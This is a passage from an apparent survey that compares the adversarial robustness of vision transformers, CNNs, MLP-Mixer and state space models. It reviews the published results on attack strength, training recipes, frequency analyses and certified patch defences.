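|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| DeiT-B | 81.3% | 20.4% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B, sharpness-aware training | 76.7% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 0.1% |
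| ResNet-50 variant | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

At ε = 0.001, all three transformers are more robust than the CNNs. But 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary image file, which stores 256 levels per colour, so saving the attacked image would round the changes away. At 0.01, which is still below the usual limit of 4/255 (0.016), every model loses almost all its accuracy. The transformers' lead therefore applies to changes much smaller than the ones people usually try to defend against.

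Aldahdooh and colleagues also concluded that transformers were more robust, but their detailed results are more mixed. Under PGD with ε = 1/255, the small ViT-S did best, while the ResNets did about as well as the large ViT-L and better than ViT-B. Their ViT-B had a clean accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 75.7% for the one in the table above, so the two groups evidently tested different weights.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues varied the pre-training data and allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to one brightness level. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, ViTs were more robust than ResNets of equal size, especially under PGD. Among models pre-trained on about 13 million images, ResNets were more robust under FGSM and ViTs were more robust under PGD.

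They suggest that FGSM works well on ViTs because the first layer processes a whole square of pixels at once, so a single gradient gives a coordinated pattern over many pixels. PGD can build up such a pattern against a ResNet too, over several steps. However, their PGD attack was mild, with eight steps of an eighth of a level each. Starting from the original image, a pixel reaches the limit only if every step moves it in the same direction.

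### Size, pre-training and the choice of attack

Many early comparisons tested a ViT-B with about 86 million parameters against a ResNet-50 with about 25 million, but size alone doesn't explain the results. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger models tended to be more robust. In tests by Shao and colleagues, however, ViT-S, with 49 million parameters, reached 48.1% at ε = 0.001, while the larger ViT-B reached 39.8%.

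Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that pre-training on larger datasets improved robustness to small attacks, but Shao and colleagues found no such benefit for CNNs. In the latter study, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images had a robust accuracy of 8.1%, compared with 13.2% for the variant without that pre-training. The models differed in more than the amount of data, so neither result isolates the effect of data amount.

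Training can affect robust accuracy more than architecture does. The table's three versions of the base ViT have the same attention layers and receptive field, but their robust accuracies at ε = 0.001 range from 20.4% to 59.8%. That spread of 39 percentage points is larger than the ordinary ViT-B's 23-point lead over VGG-16.

The measured gap between models also depends on the attack. Under a 40-step PGD attack, ViT-B and DeiT-B were almost equal, at 48.9% and 46.6%. Under AutoAttack, ViT-B was 19 points ahead, so PGD had overestimated DeiT-B's robustness much more than ViT-B's.

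### A certificate based on random noise

Shao and colleagues found that ViTs also led in certified robustness. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most common classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂. Then, with high probability, no change to the image with a Euclidean length below

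R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, probabilities of 90% and 10% give a radius of 0.32.

A separate network removed most of the noise from each copy before classification. At a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 39.7% for ViT-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. But ViT-S also classified more of the denoised images correctly, 64.8% compared with about 48% for ResNet-50, so the gap in certified accuracy may come mostly from how well the two models tolerate leftover random noise. Vision transformers also tolerate random noise well in other tests.

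### High and low frequencies

To explain the transformers' lead, Shao and colleagues separated the attacks by spatial frequency. High frequencies are rapid variations from pixel to pixel, such as fine texture, and low frequencies are gradual changes in shading. They computed ordinary PGD changes, removed either the high or the low frequencies, and added what was left to the image. With ε = 0.01, the results were:

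| Model | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.8% | 33.4% | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 variant | 59.0% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| ViT-B with a ResNet in front | 79.0% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

ViT-B is much more robust than the ResNet to the high-frequency part of the attack and slightly less robust to the low-frequency part. Shao and colleagues think CNNs learn fine edges and textures that help predict the class but are easy to alter without anyone noticing. Putting a ResNet in front of the transformer's attention layers raised clean accuracy from 75.7% to 84.0% but brought back the sensitivity to high frequencies.

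A result from Aldahdooh and colleagues fits this explanation. They tried to repair attacked images by smoothing or compressing them, which mainly removes high frequencies. This did little for plain ViTs, as expected if the damage was in other frequencies. But they also describe the changes crafted against ResNet-50 as concentrated in the low frequencies, and those against ViTs as spread over the whole range. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks on CNNs rely on high frequencies.

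It is also unclear how much of this is due to attention. Fine texture within a 16 by 16 square enters the model through the linear map that turns the square into a token, before any attention. MLP-Mixer also cuts the image into squares, yet it kept only 6.7% under the high-frequency part, so the cutting can't be the whole explanation. However, MLP-Mixer also lacked ViT-B's pre-training on a larger dataset.

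Kim, Kim and Lee, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, tested whether attacks that target other frequencies would change the ranking. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). They optimised changes to the pixels, the magnitudes or the phases by minimising

λ · D − L,

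where D is the squared difference between the original and the attacked image, L is the classification loss, and λ sets how much the attack has to avoid visible distortion.

Distortion is measured in decibels, where higher values mean smaller changes. A change of 4/255 to every pixel corresponds to 36 decibels, and a change of 1/255 corresponds to 48. Changing pixels was the most effective attack on ResNets, while changing phases was most effective on ViTs and Swin. When the attacks were strong enough to succeed often, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel changes but more vulnerable to changes in magnitude or phase. Above about 45–50 decibels, where the attacks seldom succeeded, some transformers were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase attacks.

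The phase result also casts doubt on the pixel attack. Changing pixels directly can produce any image that changing phases can. If the phase attack succeeds more often at the same distortion, the pixel attack must have missed changes that would have worked. Some of transformers' apparent robustness to ordinary attacks may therefore come from how those attacks search for changes.

DeiT-S was an exception because the pixel attack was the most effective against it. Kim and colleagues attribute this to distillation, in which DeiT-S learned to imitate a CNN's outputs. A version of DeiT-S trained without distillation was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. So the type of change a transformer resists best depends partly on its training.

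### Matched training

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) more carefully compared DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data, reaching clean accuracies of 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. The optimisers and data augmentation (random alterations to the training images) still differed at this stage.

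Without adversarial training, DeiT-S had a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 had 17.8% under AutoAttack with ε = 0.001. That gap of about four points is smaller than the 17 points Shao and colleagues had found, with 30.2% for a public DeiT-S and 13.2% for their ResNet-50 variant. At the usual attack strength of ε = 4/255, both models dropped to zero.

Bai and colleagues next trained both models against a one-step version of PGD with ε = 4/255. ResNet-50 trained normally, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% robust accuracy under five-step PGD. They concluded that attacks combined with heavy data augmentation made the training images too hard to learn from. When they increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S's robust accuracy rose to about 44%.

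These are the results of the adversarially trained models:

| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 40.3% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 40.3% | 35.5% |

With its usual ReLU units, ResNet-50 was nine points less robust than DeiT-S under AutoAttack. Replacing ReLU with GELU, the activation that transformers use, eliminated the gap. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's changes smoothly. Adversarial training uses gradients to find attacks, and earlier work had linked the jump in ReLU's slope to worse results.

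This is strong evidence that the original nine-point gap didn't come from attention, because the substitution didn't change ResNet-50's filters or receptive field. It doesn't prove that attention has no effect, since the models still differed in many ways and those differences could cancel out.

Bai and colleagues looked for training settings that worked for each model, because an identical recipe would have favoured one of the two. DeiT-S lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points of robust accuracy under 100-step PGD when trained with the usual CNN recipe, and adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, the optimiser that transformers normally use.

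### Texture patches

Bai and colleagues also tested an attack that chooses textures from a prepared collection and pastes them onto the image in four patches, covering up to 10% of it. This time the models had no adversarial training. At first, DeiT-S was far more robust, with 47.7% accuracy under attack compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50.

DeiT-S's training had used three kinds of augmentation that ResNet-50's had not. When Bai and colleagues added CutMix, the image-pasting technique, to ResNet-50's training, its robust accuracy rose to 49.1%. With both CutMix and RandAugment, which applies random changes such as rotation or altered colours, it reached 52.4%. Against ten patches, this ResNet-50 had 34.5% accuracy, 5.6 points more than DeiT-S.

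These results differ greatly from those of Gu and colleagues, who found that one optimised patch fooled DeiT-S about twice as often as a ResNet-50 with the same training. The attacks probably explain the difference. A texture from a fixed collection mostly hides part of the object and adds misleading detail, much as CutMix does during training. An optimised patch can also draw the transformer's attention to itself. In both studies, transformers have no general advantage against patches once the CNN gets similar training.

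### Shifted data

On images that no attacker had altered, a difference remained. Bai and colleagues compared the normally trained models on three collections. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, ImageNet-C contains ordinary photographs with noise, blur and other corruption, and Stylized-ImageNet keeps the shapes of objects but replaces their textures. For ImageNet-C the score measures errors, so lower is better:

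| Model | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C (errors) | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| ResNet-50, taught by DeiT-S | 5.2% | 54.2 | 9.8% |
| DeiT-S | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |
| DeiT-S, taught by ResNet-50 | 10.9% | 49.3 | 11.9% |

Neither a better training recipe nor distillation from DeiT-S brought ResNet-50 up to DeiT-S's level. DeiT-S kept most of its advantage even when it was distilled from a ResNet-50. After 300 epochs, it also outperformed a ResNet-101 with twice as many parameters and about the same clean accuracy, though its lead on ImageNet-A was only 1.6 points.

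The figures for ImageNet-A probably exaggerate the difference. Bhojanapalli and colleagues point out that its creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, which may make them harder for ResNets in general. But the models rank in the same order on the other two collections. Transformers seem to cope better with unfamiliar images because of their architecture, but this advantage didn't carry over to optimised attacks.

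### Tuning adversarial training for transformers

A transformer can look fragile only because adversarial training failed. Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, trained models on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette with ε = 8/255. Without a limit on the length of each gradient, ViT-B and DeiT-S both ended up at 10% accuracy on each dataset, no better than guessing. The gradients had grown out of control at the very start of training. With the limit, ViT-B had a robust accuracy of 48.3% on CIFAR-10 and 64.2% on Imagenette. The same limit made almost no difference to CNNs.

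Ordinary pre-training on ImageNet was just as important. Without it, ViT-B couldn't fit the attacked training images well. Pre-training raised robust accuracy by about 16 points on average, and using a much larger dataset of 14 million images gave no further improvement. By contrast, Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from pre-training in normally trained models. Pre-training may help by giving adversarial training a better starting point rather than by making the model robust in itself.

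With their final recipe, Mo and colleagues obtained these AutoAttack results:

| Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Imagenette, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5 million | 49.0% | 61.0% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 66.9 million | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| ViT-B | about 86 million | 49.1% | 67.0% |
| Swin-T | 27.5 million | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| Swin-S | 48.8 million | 44.9% | 73.8% |

The CNNs beat Swin by at least four points on CIFAR-10 but trail it by about ten on Imagenette. Mo and colleagues think that Swin's design suits large images better than CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel ones. The comparison also favours the transformers, because they were trained with a carefully tuned recipe and the CNNs with the default one.

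In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 with the same ε, Shao and colleagues found that a ViT and a large Wide ResNet were almost equally robust after training with PGD. The ViT, which used patches of 4 by 4 pixels, had a robust accuracy of 47.6%, compared with 48.4% for the Wide ResNet and 44.4% for a small ResNet-18. The ViT's clean accuracy was 85.9%, higher than the Wide ResNet's 80.3% and the ResNet-18's 77.3%.

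### Starting with weaker attacks

Mo and colleagues raised robust accuracy further by changing the training attacks in two ways. Early in training, the first method ignores the gradient through randomly chosen attention layers when it computes an attack. The share of ignored layers falls steadily to zero. The second method removes the attack from randomly chosen squares of the image, on a similar schedule. Together they raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 49.1% to 50.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.0% to 69.6% on Imagenette.

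These results don't show that attention makes a model fragile, because the methods leave the forward pass unchanged and the final model uses attention in the same way as before. The methods mainly weaken the early attacks. Only attention connects the squares to the classification token, so an attack that ignored the gradient through every attention layer would get no information about how to change the image.

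Gains were largest where ordinary adversarial training had worked poorly. The score of ConViT-B, a vision transformer whose attention initially favors nearby tokens, rose from 34.2% to 49.3% on CIFAR-10. Its architecture stayed the same, so the low first score was due to a problem with the training.

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, also started with weaker attacks, raising ε gradually over the first ten passes. They trained XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million parameters, on ImageNet with ε = 4/255. The usual recipe for vision transformers gave a robust accuracy of 28.7%. The gradual start added 0.7 points, dropping heavy augmentation added 9.4, and a stronger penalty on large weights added 3.0, bringing it to 41.8%. Clean accuracy also rose slightly.

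The advice in these papers conflicts. Bai and colleagues found heavy augmentation necessary for DeiT-S, while Debenedetti and colleagues got better results without it, once they had increased the penalty on large weights. Mo and colleagues recommend some heavy augmentation and an optimiser that had worked badly for Bai and colleagues. The papers used different datasets, pre-training and models, so each recipe may be right for its own experiments. But if a comparison uses only one recipe, readers can't tell whether an architecture did badly because it is weaker or because the training settings didn't suit it.

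Training against one-step attacks saves a great deal of computing time but adds the risk of catastrophic overfitting, an abrupt failure in which the model becomes very accurate under the one-step attack while its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that this happens because the training attack always moves the same distance, so the model becomes robust only at the points where the attack lands. One model they trained with ε = 8/255 did well under one-step attacks of size 6/255 but badly under much smaller ones of size 2/255.

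Shao and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried fast one-step training on a ViT. Debenedetti and colleagues saw a milder version in their largest model, XCiT-L12. After one-step training, its robust accuracy was 43.8%, lower than the 45.2% of a model less than half its size. The larger model had looked slightly better under ten-step PGD, and only stronger attacks showed that it was worse. Training it with two steps raised its robust accuracy to 47.6%.

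### Changes in the attention maps

Adversarial training might also change how a model distributes its attention. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked at attention in a ViT-B before and after fine-tuning. Despite the title, they used blurred and noisy images instead of optimised attacks, so their results are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. They fine-tuned six versions of the model, each on 10,000 images with one type and level of corruption.

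They measured how widely each token spreads its attention by the entropy

H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the token's attention weights p. It is 0 if one token gets all the attention and 5.3 if 197 tokens share it equally. In the original model, blurring an image changed the entropy more than it did in the versions fine-tuned on blur. Fine-tuning on noise changed attention less, especially in later layers.

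Gao and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on blur helps the model focus on specific squares. But they describe the sign of the entropy difference in two incompatible ways, so it isn't clear whether attention became narrower or wider. Nafez and colleagues, who did use PGD in training, found that their adversarially trained model spread its attention more widely than the normally trained one.

Fine-tuning on blurred images improved accuracy on them from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. It gave almost no protection against noise, and training on noise gave almost none against blur. The model's internal features responded to corruption in nearly the same way as before fine-tuning. If protection doesn't carry over between two simple kinds of corruption, these attention maps are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a PGD attack.

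### Robust accuracy on ImageNet

The best evidence on adversarially trained models comes from ImageNet, where Debenedetti and colleagues used their recipe on several architectures and collected results for others. All these models faced AutoAttack with ε = 4/255:

| Model | How it combines distant regions | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELU | Convolution | 25 million | 67.4% | 35.5% |
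| Wide ResNet-50 | Convolution | 68 million | 68.5% | 38.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 29 million | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Local averaging | 22 million | 66.2% | 34.7% |
| DeiT-S | Global attention | 22 million | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | Attention between features | 26 million | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| XCiT-L12 | Attention between features | 104 million | 73.8% | 47.6% |
| Swin-B, recipe of Mo and colleagues | Windowed attention | 88 million | 74.4% | 38.6% |
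| Swin-B, EasyRobust recipe | Windowed attention | 88 million | 75.1% | 47.4% |

EasyRobust is a software library for adversarial training, and its developers trained Swin-B for 300 passes, three times as many as Debenedetti and colleagues used. The two versions of Swin-B differ by almost nine points, as much as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T differ. Much of the variation in the table could therefore come from training.

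When Debenedetti and colleagues published their results, XCiT-L12 replaced the Wide ResNet-50 in the table as the top ImageNet model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by AutoAttack accuracy. But this is weak evidence about standard self-attention, because XCiT computes its attention weights between features instead of between tokens.

Among the models with standard global attention or convolution, neither design is consistently more robust. DeiT-S is 2.4 points ahead of ResNet-50 but 6.5 points behind ConvNeXt-T. If global attention were a serious weakness against small changes to every pixel, DeiT-S should also have trailed ResNet-50, especially as the two have similar clean accuracies. ConvNeXt-T is also more accurate on clean images, so its lead may come from a better overall design.

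PoolFormer is a closer comparison because it shares a transformer's layout but has no attention. DeiT-S is 3.2 points more robust with the light recipe, but PoolFormer is 1.4 points more robust with the usual heavy augmentation. When Debenedetti and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the change instead of its size at each pixel, the two models were almost equally robust under the light recipe, at 36.2% for DeiT-S and 36.0% for PoolFormer. The comparison isn't exact, because PoolFormer uses less computation and needed a weaker penalty on large weights in the main test.

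These comparisons show no consistent gap attributable to global attention. It could still have a small effect in either direction, because changes in training often move robust accuracy by five to ten points and could easily hide it. The gap between PCT and DGCNN on point clouds has no clear counterpart here, even though both kinds of experiment used adversarial training and attacks on the whole input.

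The evidence doesn't extend to patches. The main results of Mo and colleagues and of Debenedetti and colleagues cover only norm-bounded attacks, and Bai and colleagues tested patches only on models without adversarial training. Fu and colleagues tested adversarially trained models against optimised patches, but only on one small pair of models.

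## What happens when the receptive field is narrowed or widened

A fair test of the argument would change only a network's receptive field and then run strong attacks. Few experiments come close. Researchers have built wide receptive fields without attention, confined attention to small windows, and narrowed the field in patch defences to limit what a patch can affect, but each approach also changes something besides the field.

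### MLP-Mixer

MLP-Mixer has a global field, like a ViT, but fixed weights. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, attacked public versions of it, ViT and ResNet. Three of these models had trained on ImageNet alone and reached almost the same clean accuracy. The last three columns give the share of images each model got wrong under attack, so lower is better:

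| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD, ε = 0.3/255 | PGD, ε = 1/255 | FGSM, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 76.7% | 68.3% | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Mixer-B | 76.5% | 63.4% | 96.2% | 69.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 86.3% | 99.5% | 89.4% |

Both models that see the whole image from the first block did better than ResNet-50, the opposite of what the argument predicts. But their clear lead under PGD is at a perturbation of 0.3/255, less than one brightness level. At one full level, PGD fools all three models nearly every time. ResNet-50 is also much smaller than the other two, and Benz and colleagues warn that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out causes other than architecture.

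At the smallest attack size, 0.1/255, the attack added about 21 percentage points of errors for the larger Mixer-L and 29 for ResNet-50. Mixer-L still had the higher total error rate, 41.1% against 35.8%, because it had already misclassified 20.0% of these images before the attack, compared with 7.0% for ResNet-50.

Mixer did far worse than ViT against universal perturbations, single patterns that an attacker adds to every image. With ε = 10/255, a pattern made for ResNet-50 fooled Mixer-B on 95.4% of images and ViT-B on 12.2%. Benz and colleagues have no explanation. Fixed weights can't be the whole reason, since a CNN's filters are fixed too.

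The result is also a bit strange, because every pattern fooled both Mixers at least 95% of the time, whichever model it came from, while larger changes that the attacker used ResNet-50 to tailor to each image fooled Mixer-B only 28.4% of the time. The test may be faulty. If the result is real, a global receptive field with fixed weights resists some attacks on the whole image and fails badly against others.

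Benz and colleagues also ran a tiny experiment with tighter controls. They trained three networks of 4.6 to 4.9 million parameters to tell an image with a vertical stripe in the centre from one with a horizontal stripe. The attacker needed a change of Euclidean length 12.6 to fool the CNN, 25.1 to fool a fully connected network, which has a global receptive field but no attention, and 27.8 to fool the ViT.

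They suggest this is because a CNN applies the same filters everywhere, so it recognises a stripe wherever it appears. In line with this, the attack on the CNN added stripes all over the image, while the attack on the fully connected network added one in the centre. Two training images can't establish much, but the CNN's weakness here seems to come from sharing filters across positions, which a comparison of receptive field widths would not reveal.

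### CNNs with very large filters

Using bigger filters also widens a CNN's receptive field. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied RepLKNet, whose filters are up to 31 by 31 positions instead of the usual 3 by 3, and compared it with ViT and ResNet models that had the same kind of pre-training.

RepLKNet was the most robust. Under FGSM with ε = 0.3, it kept 35.7% accuracy, while ViT and ResNet fell to almost zero. FGSM takes only one step, so that figure probably overstates RepLKNet's robustness, but RepLKNet also stayed ahead under PGD with ε = 0.006 as the number of steps increased.

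A transfer attack also fooled RepLKNet least often, but its result can be fairly compared only with those of the other CNNs. Chen and colleagues attacked the CNNs with images crafted against ViT-B, and the ViTs with images crafted against RepLKNet. At ε = 0.03, the attack fooled RepLKNet 39.2% of the time, ResNet-50 47.7% and a large Big Transfer model 44.6%.

They then ran almost exactly the experiment that the argument needs. They trained a small ConvNeXt five times, changing only the filter width:

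| Filter width | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.4% | 5.2% | 28.9% |
| 7 | 80.7% | 7.8% | 29.9% |
| 13 | 81.3% | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| 31 | 81.4% | 10.2% | 31.3% |
| 51 | 81.6% | 10.7% | 31.8% |

Wider filters improved results on both ImageNet-A, which contains difficult photographs, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. Most of the gain had appeared by width 13. Shrinking RepLKNet's filters to 3 by 3 had a larger effect, cutting its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 29.4% to 14.6%.

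Neither experiment included an adversarial attack. A wider field helped these CNNs with unusual images, and RepLKNet resisted attacks better than some networks with narrower filters, but we don't know whether the filter width caused the resistance. Wider filters also have more weights (961 per channel at width 31, compared with 9 at width 3), so capacity grew along with the field.

### State space models

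State space models include Mamba3D and PointMamba, which appeared in the point cloud tests. In the simplest form, the internal state h and the output y at step t are

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ and yₜ = C hₜ,

where xₜ is the current token. A token k steps back therefore contributes C AᵏB x to the output. If A were the single number 0.9, the contribution would fade to 35% of its original size after 10 steps and 0.003% after 100. The Mamba family computes B, C and the rate of fading from the tokens themselves, so the model can keep some information much longer than the rest.

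VMamba, a version of Mamba for images, scans the grid of image patches along four paths, so any patch can influence any other. Like a ViT, it has a global receptive field and input-dependent weights, but it doesn't use a softmax, in which one token's weight can increase only if the weights of others decrease.

Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, compared it with transformers under two attacks. One was five-step PGD on the whole image with ε = 1/255. The other was the Patch-Fool attack on randomly chosen squares:

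| Model | How it combines squares | Clean accuracy | PGD | One patch | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Global attention | 79.8% | 16.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Swin-T | Windowed attention | 81.2% | 7.3% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| VMamba-T | Scanning | 82.2% | 28.3% | 50.7% | 11.5% |
| DeiT-B | Global attention | 81.8% | 21.6% | 25.4% | 0.0% |
| Swin-B | Windowed attention | 83.5% | 21.6% | 43.7% | 2.2% |
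| VMamba-B | Scanning | 83.2% | 33.8% | 59.7% | 10.2% |

Swin is much more robust than DeiT to a single adversarial patch, but it is no more robust under PGD, and at the smaller model size it is clearly less robust. We would expect this if a narrow receptive field mostly limits how far local damage can spread.

VMamba was the most robust model under every attack in the table, even though it has a global receptive field. Gu and colleagues' test of MLP-Mixer suggested that input-dependent weights make transformers vulnerable to patches, but VMamba has those too. The remaining possible cause is softmax, which makes tokens compete for weight and can give nearly all of it to one token.

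VMamba's scores may overstate its robustness. Du and colleagues found that the attack had trouble estimating gradients for A, and that the parameter controlling the rate of fading acted as a defence against white-box attacks. Both findings could mean that the attack missed changes that would have fooled the model. Five steps of PGD is also too weak a test to count as evidence for a new defence.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad et al., 2024) reports more mixed results. Small state space models resisted white-box attacks better than Swin, but large ones did not. The models withstood low-frequency changes well, but their performance dropped quickly under high-frequency ones. After adversarial fine-tuning, they beat the other architectures on high-resolution images, while ViTs did better on the small images in CIFAR.

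### Attention confined to windows

Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, changed one component at a time in DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, and retrained it. One of the changes replaced global attention with attention inside local windows. This is the closest anyone has come to narrowing the field of a transformer while keeping the rest. The attacks could change each pixel by one brightness level, and PGD took five steps:

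| Change to DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2% | 22.3% | 6.2% |
| Local windows | 69.1% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| Convolution added to the feed-forward network | 73.9% | 31.9% | 12.7% |
| Average of all tokens instead of a classification token | 72.4% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

Mao and colleagues concluded from the FGSM results that local windows may harm robustness, but the evidence is thin. With local windows, robust accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, but clean accuracy fell by 3.1, and both versions kept about 30% of their clean accuracy under attack. Under PGD, the stronger attack, the windowed version was more robust by 2.8 points.

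Whether local windows helped or hurt depended on the attack, and both differences were small. But local windows clearly reduced accuracy on images that no attacker had altered, from 32.6% to 28.7% on ImageNet-R and from 20.3% to 16.6% on a collection of sketches.

The other rows are more informative than those for windowed attention. Averaging the final tokens and adding convolution to the feed-forward network each roughly doubled robust accuracy under PGD, although both leave attention's receptive field global. Under FGSM, even the number of heads mattered more than windowed attention did. Robust accuracy rose from 17.6% with one head to 25.2% with eight.

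Mao and colleagues also cite Swin-T as an example of windows damaging robustness. It scored 7.3% under PGD, compared with 16.7% for DeiT-S. But the larger Swin-B and DeiT-B both scored 21.3%. None of these models had adversarial training. Mao and colleagues also didn't test the windowed DeiT-Ti against patches, where narrowing the field should help most.

### Classifying an image in strips

A patch defence can narrow the field without redesigning any layers by showing the network only part of the image at a time. *(De)randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) classifies narrow vertical strips of the image separately and takes a vote over the predictions. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to ViTs.

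Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide and a 19-pixel-wide strip starts at each horizontal position, wrapping around to the left if it passes the right edge. A patch m pixels wide overlaps at most m + s − 1 strips of width s. This is PatchGuard's formula for features, with strip width in place of receptive field size. A 32-pixel patch overlaps 50 of the 224 strips, so it can't change the other 174 votes, whatever it contains.

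Each vote the attacker changes can move from the leading class to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. The leading class is therefore safe if it is ahead by more than 2 × 50 = 100 votes. With 160 votes against 40, the worst patch still leaves it ahead by 110 to 90, so the image is certified. With 140 against 60, the attacker could turn the result into 90 to 110. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence, as long as the patch is no larger than assumed.

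Classifying an image from a strip that covers 8% of it is difficult. A CNN has to process the blank area outside the strip as part of the image, so its filters respond to a false edge at the strip's border, and features from the blank area enter the final average. A ViT can leave out the tokens outside the strip. Softmax then divides all the attention among the remaining tokens, and their position vectors still encode where they belong in the image.

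Dropping tokens also reduces computation. Most 19-pixel strips touch two columns of the 14 × 14 grid, which leaves 28 tokens instead of 196 and reduces the number of token pairs to compare by a factor of 49. This saving is important because the defence needs many predictions per image.

*Filtered-ViT* (Khanal, Faid and Narayan, 2025) tested both kinds of network with this defence. With one patch covering 1% of the image, robust accuracy was 43.8% for the smoothed ViT and 30.2% for a ResNet-50. With a patch covering 3%, accuracy fell to 38.4% and 21.1% respectively.

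How much of this comes from global attention is less clear than the explanation suggests. Malik and colleagues blacked out random squares and measured accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet images:

| Missing area | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| Half, in 16-pixel squares | 2.4% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
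| Half, in 8-pixel squares | 0.6% | 58.1% | 40.0% | 88.4% | 58.3% |

ResNet-50 collapses, but ConvNeXt-B, which is also a CNN, copes with 16-pixel squares about as well as ViT-B. Swin, with local attention, copes best.

ViT-B no longer copes well with missing image pieces when they are smaller than its tokens. Each token contains four 8-pixel pieces, so if half the pieces are missing at random, only about one token in 16 stays intact. A ViT seems to handle missing information well mainly when whole tokens are missing. Dropping tokens comes close to this case, which may explain why the strip defence suits ViTs better than the general comparison with CNNs would suggest.

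### PatchCURE

Unlike the strip defence, which narrows the receptive field throughout the network, PatchCURE narrows it only in the early layers. This limits a patch to corrupting one block of intermediate features. PatchCURE masks the blocks it could have corrupted and passes the remaining features to later layers with a wide field. The trade-off depends on where the network switches from narrow to wide.

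Switching from narrow to wide fields early gives most of the network a wide field, which helps accuracy, but the defence has to rerun all the later layers for every mask. Suppose a network has 12 layers that take equal compute, and the defence uses 36 masks. If it masks the image itself, it runs 36 × 12 = 432 layers. If the first nine layers have narrow fields and run only once, the total is 9 + 36 × 3 = 117.

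Masking after the last layer takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction, but every layer then has a narrow receptive field. Widening the receptive field of the early layers enlarges the block that a patch can corrupt, so the masks have to be larger too.

The versions of PatchCURE that run nearly as fast as an undefended model improved clean and certified accuracy by 16 to 23 percentage points over earlier defences of similar speed. Its slowest versions matched the best certified accuracy of the time. As with the strips, the certificate covers attackers who know the defence. A narrow field is clearly useful for certification because it makes a proof possible, but it doesn't by itself make the undefended network robust.

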